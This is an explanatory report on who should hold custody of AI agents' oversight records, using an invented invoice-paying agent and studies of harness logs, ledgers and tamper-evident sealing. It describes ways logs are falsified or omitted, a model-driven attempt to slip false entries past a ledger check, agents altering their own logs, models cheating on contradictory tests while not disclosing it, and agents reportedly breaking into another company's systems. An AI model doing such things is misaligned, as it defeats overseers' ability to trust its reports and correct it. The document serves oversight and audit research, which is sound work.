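# Who Should Hold Custody of an AI Agent's Oversight Records

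## What oversight records are and what custody of them means

An oversight record is any stored account of what an AI agent did that people use to check its conduct. The term covers the actions the agent took, the messages it exchanged, the reasoning it wrote out, the approvals people gave it and the alerts that monitoring software raised. The company that runs an agent usually keeps these records, even though they may be the best evidence that the company broke a rule or harmed someone. Custody of a record means control over what goes into it, whether anyone can change it afterwards, how long it is kept and who can read it.

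### The agent and its harness

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that plan and carry out interactions with the open-ended world outside them, such as placing a phone call or ordering from a web shop. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. For the agent to act, other software has to read that text, recognise a request for a tool (such as a program that searches a mailbox or sends a payment), run the tool and return the result to the model, which then writes its next request. This loop can repeat many times in a single run.

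Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. Macedo's stricter definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four things: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what the model sees, and at least one control, such as a hard limit, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, for example, describes the coding assistant Claude Code as the layer around the company's Claude models that provides the tools and manages the context.

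The harness also normally writes the record of the run, as *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out, and this is its most important job for custody. It is the convenient place to keep a log because it carries the model's requests out and brings the results back. Whoever runs the harness therefore determines, by configuration or by neglect, what the record contains.

### An agent that pays invoices

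Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent automatically reads it, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, and instructs the firm's bank to pay. The firm requires a member of the finance staff to approve any payment above 5,000 euros. It also requires that someone phone the supplier before any agent or human changes the supplier's bank details, because thieves have long used forged notices of a new account to steal such payments.

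The firm is invented, but its set-up is ordinary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found six business platforms whose deployed agents are often triggered by an event, such as a new email, and carry out the task with no human involved.

The furniture maker's agent could leave five kinds of oversight record:

- tool calls: what the model asked a tool to do, with the exact values it supplied, and what the tool returned
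- messages: the supplier's email, the agent's reply, anything it sent to other agents
- written reasoning: the text in which the model works through a problem before acting, including plans it rejected
- approvals: who allowed an action, and when
- monitor alerts: warnings from separate software that watches the agent, for instance that a supplier's account number changed minutes before a large payment

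One entry, for a payment to a supplier called Larch Timber, might look like this:

```
time:       2026-03-04 09:21:44
agent:      invoice-agent 2.4
request:    email from Larch Timber, invoice 4471
tool:       send_payment
arguments:  8,400 euros, Larch Timber, account ending 7730
approval:   A. Moreau, 09:21:40
result:     bank accepts, reference 55-1902
```

Most of the record's value is in the line that lists the arguments. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can tell that something happened but cannot reconstruct what. An entry reading only "payment sent" would have the same defect.

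*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists what the record of a human decision should hold: the approver's identity and authority, the information in front of them, the decision, the time and any modifications. The information in front of the approver is easy to forget, but it determines what they approved. For example, if Moreau's screen showed only a name and a sum, Moreau did not approve an account number. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds less obvious events worth logging, such as permission checks, the use of passwords and other credentials, changes to the agent's memory and the installation of new add-ons.

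Products vary a good deal in what they show. Of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found 10 that provide detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and 12 that offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hits a limit. Those figures come from public documentation. Some of the companies may well keep fuller records internally, but outsiders have no way to know whether they do.

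### The parties

In this example, the furniture maker is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. The developer is the AI company that trained the model. Sometimes one company is both, as when an AI laboratory runs its own agents. A verifier is any outsider who checks what happened, such as the firm's external auditor, a regulator, an investor, or Larch Timber if it wants to find out where its money went. The custodian is whoever holds a record and can preserve it, delete it or hand it over. By default, the operator is the custodian.

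The agent and the operator together make up the monitored party, the side whose conduct the records could show to be wrong. Records that show or suggest this are adverse data. The agent and operator belong together because AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so a person or company has to answer for what they do. But their conduct can diverge. An agent with access to its own log file may alter it without the operator's knowledge, and an operator may hide its agent's conduct from outsiders. A custody arrangement has to work in both cases.

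Two other companies are harder to classify as inside or outside the monitored party. The model's developer is formally outside when somebody else runs the agent, but it is hardly neutral, since a log that reflects badly on the furniture maker may also show that the model ignored an instruction. The furniture maker may also have rented the harness from a software platform. Staufer and colleagues describe such agents as a joint product of the platform and the business using it, in which neither fully controls or can see what the other contributes. The platform's status as an outsider depends on whether the furniture maker could have it change or erase the log.

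### Five powers of custody

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* distinguishes logs from audit records, terms that engineers often use interchangeably. A log is whatever the software outputs, while an audit record is subject to requirements for retention, access, integrity and accountability. Someone has to apply each requirement, and different parties can apply different ones. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to establish whether it complied with policy and, if not, who was responsible. Producing, preserving and exposing evidence are nearly a full list of the powers that make up custody, though it helps to divide them a little further.

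| Power | What its holder controls | Usual holder for the invoice agent | Who else could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write | which events enter the record, and in what detail | the furniture maker, through its harness | the bank, for each payment instruction it receives |
| To seal | the moment after which any change will show | the harness, or nobody | an outside timestamping service |
| To store or delete | where the record sits and how long it survives | the firm's IT department | an archive from which the firm cannot erase |
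| To release | who gets a copy, of which parts, and when | the firm's management | a custodian with standing instructions |
| To examine | which questions to ask of the record, and with what tools | the firm's own staff | the external auditor |

A seal is a computed value, such as a digital signature or a chain of checksums, that stops matching if anyone alters the record. The powers are easy to divide among different parties. The bank already writes its own entry for every payment, whatever the harness logs, and an outside archive could store the firm's records without being able to read them.

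Dividing the power to write records can leave the powers to store and release them with one party. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example of an agent that sends emails for a firm. Three separate systems record each email: the agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs the permission a person gave, and a mail gateway logs the delivery. But the firm's own identity team exports the server's log, and its IT department exports the gateway's. That separation may be enough for an internal auditor checking the team that runs the agent, but when a regulator checks the firm, the monitored party is the whole firm, which still stores and releases all three logs.

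Current guidance tends to leave the powers with the companies involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that "authorised parties" must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions. It asks developers to build the logging and deployers (called operators above) to configure the protection of the logs. This division of labour is sensible because these companies have the access, but it does not settle who should be able to stop the furniture maker from deleting last March's records.

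### How adverse data fails to arrive

Suppose the invoice agent pays 8,400 euros to a thief. Evidence of this can fail to reach a verifier in five ways.

The harness may never record an adverse fact. This can happen without bad intent, for example if no programmer thought to log changes to the supplier list. Dai and colleagues found an instance in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time, and when a model sends several in one reply, it refuses the reply and records neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this or one other reason. A false entry also omits the adverse fact, as when the harness logs an approval that nobody gave and so fails to record that approval was missing.

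An employee of the furniture maker could rewrite the entry afterwards, and so could software that the firm installed in good faith. Most agents keep a plain text log in JSON, and according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite it.

Someone may delete an oversight record or lose it. A firm that clears its logs every thirty days will have nothing to show if Larch Timber complains forty days after the event. In Zhao's email case, an hour of the authorization server's log disappears during a move to new storage.

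An operator may hold an intact record but withhold all or part of it. It often has a decent reason, since logs are full of personal data and business secrets. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore proposes different views for different readers. Auditors would get the policy versions, permissions and overrides, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and a way to seek redress. But if the operator alone decides what is too private to release, it can withhold data that reflects badly on it by calling that data private.

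A record can also arrive too late. If the auditor first sees the March payments the following spring, the money may be long gone even if the log is perfect. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes timing in its definition of control, which requires people who can detect a problem and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

These failures depend on different powers, so giving an outsider one power fixes only some of them. For example, storing records in an archive that the firm cannot erase prevents deletion, but it does not help if the harness never recorded an event.

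### Integrity and completeness

A record has integrity if it has not changed since somebody wrote it. It is complete if it contains every relevant event. People run these together constantly, and a short log shows why they should not:

```
1  09:14:02  read_invoice  no. 4471, Larch Timber, 8,400 euros
2  09:21:40  approval      A. Moreau: 8,400 euros to Larch Timber
3  09:21:44  send_payment  8,400 euros to account ending 7730
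```

All three lines are true. The sum is above 5,000 euros and a person approved it, so the firm seems to have kept its rule. But no line records that at 09:14:09 the agent, acting on a forged email, had changed Larch Timber's account from one ending 2218 to one ending 7730, or that nobody had telephoned.

If the firm seals the log and an employee later edits line 3 to read 2218, the seal no longer matches, so a verifier can detect the failure of integrity. The seal does not reveal the missing event, because it covers only the three lines that exist and still matches them. To discover the gap, a verifier needs something the harness did not write, such as the supplier database's own change history or a letter from Larch Timber requesting payment. Zhao's email case follows the same pattern. The agent's log verifies and contains three emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four. This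 discrepancy does not identify the cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Which events count as "relevant" depends on the rule the verifier wants to check. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the verifier cannot determine from the log whether the rule was followed or broken, however many other events the log contains. For example, a furniture maker that logs ten thousand payments but no telephone calls cannot use that log to show that anyone made the calls.

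### The question of custody

Which of the five powers may the monitored party keep?

"All of them" describes common practice, and it leaves the verifier dependent on the party under examination. If the furniture maker's own log shows the forbidden change of account, it is excellent evidence against the furniture maker, but a log that shows nothing wrong is only weak evidence in the furniture maker's favor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in calling an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Dependence on the examined party is already a practical problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided who the outside investigators were and what they saw, as Jackson and Ford reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*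 (2026).

"None of them" also has drawbacks. The furniture maker needs its logs every day to correct errors and answer suppliers. Its harness can also record details that a bank never sees, such as which email prompted a payment. Each outside copy adds another place from which staff names and account numbers can leak. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* concedes that stronger evidence means keeping more records for longer, and proposes reserving tamper-evident storage for the records that an audit depends on.

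So each power has to be considered separately. For the furniture maker, the test is whether keeping that power would let the firm or its agent hide the change of account from the auditor and Larch Timber until the money could no longer be recovered.

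## Who writes the record of an agent's actions

The furniture maker's three-line log for 4 March omits the change to Larch Timber's account number. If the account had always ended in 7730, an honest firm would have produced the same three lines. An auditor who has only those lines therefore cannot tell whether fraud occurred. Zhao proves this, and the proof also shows what kind of extra record would help.

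### Why a firm's own log cannot clear it

Zhao starts with a claim about many actions, such as that in March the agent never changed a supplier's bank details unless someone had telephoned first. Before anyone reads a record, the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A claim like "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so no record could settle it.

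A claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* when the records show that an action in its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* when evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the missing record.

In the proof's model, the audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It can omit actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as a bank, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A "world" is one possible history of the month, including the records left behind. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true.

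Larch Timber's account number may always have ended in 7730, or the agent may have changed it that morning without a phone call while the harness logged nothing. The rule has the same three lines as input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable", which is Zhao's lemma.

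The coverage corollary extends this result to any log. If, whatever happened in March, one more violation could have occurred without changing any independent record the rule uses, then a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, one more violation that the firm left out of its log would make the claim false without changing the records, so the lemma applies. Sealing the log does not help, because the firm's entries, and therefore the seal, are the same in both cases.

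The proof considers what is possible and does not use probabilities. Working auditors take samples and accept some risk of error, but Zhao deliberately leaves this aside. If an auditor knew that a harness dropped one entry in a thousand at random, a log showing no problems would be decent evidence of a month without problems. But the auditor could learn that rate only by comparing the harness's logs with some other account, and the rate would be of little use in auditing a firm that chooses which entries to drop.

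### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

The earlier email case shows how Zhao's verdicts work. The firm's policy lets its agent send an attachment outside the firm only under a grant, which is a permission that a signed-in person approves beforehand on the authorization server. The grant names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The claim is that every such email in March complied.

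The logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway show that one email complied. They agree on its recipient and fingerprint, and the approval came four seconds before delivery. A second email went to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The agent logged the confirmation, but the server's log contains no grant for the email. If that log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. For a third email, the relevant hour of the server's log is lost. A grant may have existed, so whether that email complied is undecidable.

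The remaining discrepancy is that the agent's signed log, which verifies, lists three emails, while the gateway lists four. The server holds no grant for the fourth, so sending it would be another violation if the agent did it. Zhao does not count it as one, because the account is shared and the gateway's entry does not establish that the agent sent the email. The verdict stays undecidable until another record, such as one that identifies the sending program, shows whether the agent sent it.

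Without the gateway, nobody would have known about the fourth email. If the gateway's log had also identified the sender, nobody would have needed to ask who sent it. The invoice agent would create the same problem if it logged in to the bank with Moreau's password, because the bank's entry would prove that a payment happened but not who made it. Giving the agent its own credentials would be an easy fix.

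### What harnesses keep today

Dai and colleagues looked for independent records in sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, most of them coding tools. They used a language model to search a fixed version of each framework's code for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They required the model to cite a file and line for every verdict, and they took the majority verdict from three passes.

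None of the sixteen frameworks kept such a record, and thirteen had nothing close. The other three kept a log to which the framework only adds entries, and one of these also computed a checksum over its own log. A second company's model repeated the audit, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. No person reviewed the verdicts on this property, so the finding rests on the two models and the lines of code they cited. The audit did not cover Claude Code or other products without public source code.

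Sealing the record with a hash chain would not have been enough. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, one of the sixteen, and then made aider falsify it. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never produced, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

Records can also lose content when nobody interferes with them. The clearest case is SWE-agent's refusal of some tool calls, described earlier. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from SWE-agent's saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 came in replies with several calls at once, 14 carried an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained. A refused call does not run, so these gaps would rarely hide damage, but they would hide an attempt to do something forbidden.

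Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses they tested would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from the contents of a record whether it is one of the misleading ones.

Commercial audit logs have also had gaps. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a way to make Microsoft's Copilot use a file without identifying it in the audit event. Datadog Security Labs found that Microsoft's Copilot Studio did not log some changes to agents. After a fix, two of the four event types again appeared only intermittently. Datadog could detect the gaps because its testers had made the changes themselves and knew what the log should contain.

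### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a doctored record by its oddities. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, eight that recreated failures from production systems and six from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then ran three of the harnesses again with GPT-5.5 for another 84 runs.

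Three models and a panel of human volunteers then read the records and were good at identifying what had been wrong with the software. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of the first 140 runs when it read the records, compared with 17% when it saw only the finished code. A record can evidently be useful to readers who cannot check it.

For the harder test, the researchers copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed one message, rewrote one (turning a failed test into a passed one, for example) or added a made-up one. They kept fixing their method until another instance of Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Readers saw one version at a time.

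| Reader | Called altered records altered | Called unaltered records altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged two in five unaltered ones. Claude performed best overall but missed half the alterations. It was no better at detecting large changes than small ones.

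Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude judged 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply to be unfaithful, but it also misjudged 5 of 13 faithful records. DeepSeek judged 8 of the 14 incomplete records to be unfaithful and misjudged 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The models also overestimated how much independent support their answers had. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and label whether each answer rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude labeled 87% of its answers this way, but a mechanical check of who wrote each passage found 69%. For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%. The check used a lenient standard, since it accepted tool outputs that only the harness had recorded. An auditor who uses a model to review an agent's log should therefore not rely on the model to identify which parts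 have independent support.

### How a second writer works

A second writer is a party outside the monitored party's control that separately records the same events. Dai and colleagues built a version of one around the harness. Their version relies on the fact that a harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings.

1. The harness can reach the model only through a relay program, which logs every request and every reply.
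2. The sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent works, logs every process that starts and every file that changes. It also logs each process's exit code, the number with which a program reports success or failure.
3. Both streams go into a ledger outside the harness, which the harness cannot edit.
4. After the run, a script divides the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
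5. The script looks for each of the ledger's units in the record. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
6. It then looks for each of the record's units in the ledger. If one has no match, the harness invented or rewrote it.

In the furniture maker's case, the ledger would contain the model's request to change the account number but the harness's log would not, and step 5 would reveal the difference. If the harness had instead added a tool output indicating that someone had phoned Larch Timber, step 6 would reveal that the ledger contained no such output.

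The comparison needs exceptions because harnesses legitimately write a few things themselves, such as error messages. The researchers defined these exceptions by where the text appears in the record, not by its wording, so a harness could not bypass the check by including an approved phrase.

### How much the ledger catches

The two comparisons exposed all 28 of aider's false records. They then faced altered records from the wider set of runs.

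| Records | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged as containing invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, checks allowed to see the originals | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, one unseen record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exceptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

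Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output goes into the record but never back to the model, so it has no match in the log of model traffic. The researchers had foreseen this and made an exception for one record format, which they later extended to two more. With all their exceptions in place, one false alarm remained, but by then they had seen the records. They therefore fixed every rule for the GPT-5.5 runs before the first run, so the 64 of 66 and the zero false alarms are the most trustworthy figures. They also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of the wrong run, and the same rules flagged every one.

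(The omission check did report something on 15 of the 84 unaltered GPT-5.5 records. These were the calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. In the last row, five of the 52 detections depended on decoding one harness's database properly, a correction the researchers made after their original script had failed to read it.)

They also gave a model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip a false entry past the check. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the run got through. A one-line fix, which lets each ledger entry support only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness that had previously raised no alarm.

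A harness could also send the same false information to the model and the record. In another experiment, the researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before either received them. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false results, and the second writer would have confirmed them if it had monitored only that traffic. The exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

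The overhead looks modest. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much, and the relay added roughly a millisecond per model call. These figures come from short programming tasks that one research team ran in a sandbox. An agent that works for weeks across a firm's email, supplier database and bank would need a second writer in many more places.

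### What the ledger misses

Even in the sandbox, the ledger had gaps. The last tool output of a run never returns to the model, so the ledger holds only the exit code of the process that produced it. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed "failed" to "passed" in such an output. The check for invented text also ignores prompts written by the harness, so an adversary who knew this could put a false entry in one. The sandbox does not log files that an agent reads but does not change, so a ledger of processes and file changes would not by itself show that an agent had looked through the payroll.

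Some actions bypass both the harness and the ledger. Suppose the invoice agent saves a payment file in a shared folder, and the firm's accounting software sends it to the bank that night. The harness may log an ordinary file save, and the bank logs a payment from the accounting software, so neither entry links the agent to the payment.

Recorders inside the operating system can close part of this gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads an agent's traffic with its model and watches the programs it starts, adding an average of 2.9% to running time across three coding tasks. It links a model's reply to later events by checking which process started which, whether file names or commands match, and whether the events occurred within half a second. The accounting software would pass only the file-name test, because it runs hours later and the agent did not start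 it. *AgentLoupe* (2026) handles such delayed actions by labelling the files and network connections an agent touches, so that an unrelated program that later uses a labelled file is also linked to the agent. Its average overhead was below 8%.

An action loses its label when it moves to a computer where the recorder is not installed. If the agent emails a colleague and persuades them to change the account number, the evidence is in the supplier database. Zhao therefore says that an auditor cannot establish that no unrecorded path exists, and recommends routing consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control and that writes its own record. For the furniture maker, those components are the supplier database and the bank, since a fraudulent payment has to pass through both.

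### A second writer that belongs to the operator

When a second party records an agent's actions, the record can serve as a check on the agent but not on the second party. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs (2026)* describes a harness that signs a receipt for each tool call with a key the model cannot use. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox when it did not, the missing receipt shows that the claim is false. But the harness holds the key, so it could sign false receipts.

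The Hearsay ledger is independent of the harness, but it belongs to whoever runs the sandbox, who can remove the database's protections and rewrite it. If the furniture maker ran both the harness and the ledger, comparing the two records could reveal a faulty harness or a misbehaving agent, but the firm could still alter them to match before its auditor arrived.

The model's provider may keep its own copy of each call, which can be checked against the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the three-harness GPT-5.5 test, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. A provider's copy also shows only what the harness sent the model, so it would not have exposed the false test results.

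Some developers already host such records. According to *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, Anthropic offers enterprise customers transcripts of agent sessions from its servers, including prompts, replies and tool activity. The test version excludes sessions that run through any of several other cloud providers. If an employee falsifies the local log, the hosted transcript could reveal it. But in a dispute over whether Claude Code malfunctioned, the transcript would come from the company that also supplied the model and the harness.

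The service that receives an agent's request is usually better placed to write the record than the company running the agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The receipt would contain the type of action, the time, the outcome and fingerprints of the input and output. The company running the agent could not forge a receipt without the service's key.

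This would give the furniture maker good evidence against a platform that ran its agent badly. It would help Larch Timber less, because the furniture maker is the owner and could decline to decrypt the receipts. Figuera also concedes that an action leaves no receipt if it calls no outside service, that services could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The first limit matters here because the agent changed Larch Timber's account number in the firm's own database. The bank could show where the money went, but not that the account number was new.

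### Reasoning that the model never writes down

A second writer can record only what the model outputs. When the model writes out its reasoning, that text can reveal more than its final report. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in most episodes. They recognised the conflict in their written reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in 27%. A ledger of only actions and final reports would have missed most of the evidence that the models had recognised the conflict.

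Often the model writes no explanation to keep. In the Hearsay study's 28 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the model sent only tool calls and no sentences, and the ledger could not supply the missing explanation. Even a full copy of a model's reasoning proves only that the model produced those words, which may leave out what determined its choice. For the invoice agent, the supplier database could prove that the account number changed at 09:14:09, and the bank could prove where the money went, but neither could show why the agent trusted the forged email.

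## How records are sealed against alteration

Suppose the furniture maker's harness did log the change to Larch Timber's account. The log for 4 March would then have four entries:

```
1  09:14:02  read_invoice    no. 4471, Larch Timber
2  09:14:09  change_account  Larch Timber, new account ending 7730
3  09:21:40  approval        A. Moreau: 8,400 euros to Larch Timber
4  09:21:44  send_payment    8,400 euros to account ending 7730
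```

Entry 2 is adverse data, and three parties might want to remove it: the agent, if the thief who sent the forged email still controls it; an employee who should have telephoned Larch Timber; and the firm, if Larch Timber sues. The techniques below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest and differ mainly in which of these parties they stop. Most make a change detectable but cannot prevent it.

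### Storage the agent cannot write to

The simplest protection is to keep the log where the agent has no permission to write. A separate logging service, running under another user account or on another machine, accepts new entries and has no command for editing old ones.

In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) built a service of this kind for agents that send each other messages. It records every tool call and whether the result came from the agent or from a separate program that ran the tool. An agent's own report never counts as proof. Ghosh tested the system on 712 false messages, and it accepted 10 without a warning. All 10 cited a real event whose result no longer held, such as a software test that passed before someone changed the code.

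This stops the agent from altering the records, even if a thief has hijacked it, but it does not stop the administrator of the logging service, who in this case works for the furniture maker. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a verifier has to trust the operator if the log runs on the operator's own systems.

### Write-once storage

Data written to write-once storage cannot be changed or erased. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give recordable CDs and paper printouts as examples. They also argue that preventing deletion requires hardware like this, because cryptography can only reveal it. The modern equivalent is cloud storage with an object lock, which prevents a file from being deleted before a set date.

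An employee who can add to such a log cannot remove entry 2. But the furniture maker owns the disc and can throw it away, or make another disc with only three entries and present it as the original. Crosby and Wallach note that write-once devices also have to work as advertised, and that an outsider usually cannot check that they do.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, also called a hash. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of an entry, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

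In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both an entry and the fingerprint before it:

```
h(0) = 0
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || entry(i) )
```

H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. SHA-256 is too laborious to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. Each entry is represented by a single number, which is the invoice number, the account number or the sum. The toy function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits.

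| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 read invoice 4471 | 7 × 0 + 4471 = 4471 | 471 |
| 2 change account to 7730 | 7 × 471 + 7730 = 11027 | 027 |
| 3 approve 8400 | 7 × 27 + 8400 = 8589 | 589 |
| 4 pay account 7730 | 7 × 589 + 7730 = 11853 | 853 |

Suppose an employee edits entry 2 to show the old account, 2218. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 471 + 2218 = 5515, so the fingerprint should be 515, but the log has 027. If the employee also replaces 027 with 515, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the auditor gets 005 and the log has 589.

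The employee can avoid a break by recomputing everything that follows, which requires no secret. Here is the log after the employee deletes the change of account and recomputes:

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 read invoice 4471 | 7 × 0 + 4471 = 4471 | 471 |
| 2 approve 8400 | 7 × 471 + 8400 = 11697 | 697 |
| 3 pay account 7730 | 7 × 697 + 7730 = 12609 | 609 |

A hash chain catches accidental damage and tampering by anyone who can alter one entry but not the rest of the file. It does not catch someone who can rewrite the whole log, because they can recompute the chain so that it still verifies.

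Removing entries from the end is even easier, since no later fingerprint depends on them. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, without recomputing the chain. The chain revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last entry. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own log, where nothing records how long the chain should be.

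Several tools now build hash chains for agents. One is halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes each tool call, model call and approval as one line of a SHA-256 chain. According to its documentation, an operator can delete the records of a bad day and seal the log again.

A chain also protects only the data that goes into the fingerprint. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a standard format for agent logs whose fingerprints cover seven fields, including the tool's name, the time and the cost. The fingerprints leave out the tool's inputs and outputs so that software can shorten or redact these without breaking the chain. An employee could therefore change the account number in the payment's inputs from 7730 to 2218, and the log would still verify. Halo-record avoids this by putting a hash of the inputs in the sealed entry. An AIVS file also comes with its own checking script.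 A dishonest firm could supply a script that always reports success, so a careful auditor would use a separately obtained copy.

### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key can prevent outsiders from recomputing the chain. The logging machine uses the key to compute a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can produce without the key. But the machine needs the key whenever it writes an entry, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too.

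Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, address this problem by making old entries impossible to alter undetectably even after a break-in. Their earlier conference paper gives the steps:

1. Before the log begins, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a first key, A(0).
2. For each entry j, the logging machine extends the hash chain and computes an authentication code for the new fingerprint with the current key, A(j).
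3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A(j)), and erases A(j).

Nobody can practically run a hash function backwards, so a thief who takes over the logging machine just after entry 2 obtains the key for entry 3 but cannot recover the earlier keys. The thief can delete the change of account but cannot forge a replacement. The trusted machine holds A(0) and can regenerate every key from it, so it will detect the deletion the next time it receives the log.

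The scheme cannot protect entries written after the break-in, since the intruder then controls what the machine writes. It also depends on the machine being trustworthy when the log began. If the furniture maker kept a copy of A(0), it could regenerate all the keys and rewrite the log from the first entry. An ordinary digital signature has the same limit, because a firm that signs its log can also sign a new version.

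### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, start from the harder case, in which the log's only author is dishonest. Their answer is to make the author prove its good behaviour to outside auditors again and again. With a hash chain, each proof would be very long, so they use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs:

```
               root
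             /      \
         P12          P34
        /   \        /   \
      F1     F2    F3     F4
      |      |     |      |
   entry 1   2     3      4
```

F1 is the hash of entry 1, P12 is the hash of F1 and F2 joined together, and the root is the hash of P12 and P34, so changing any entry changes the root.

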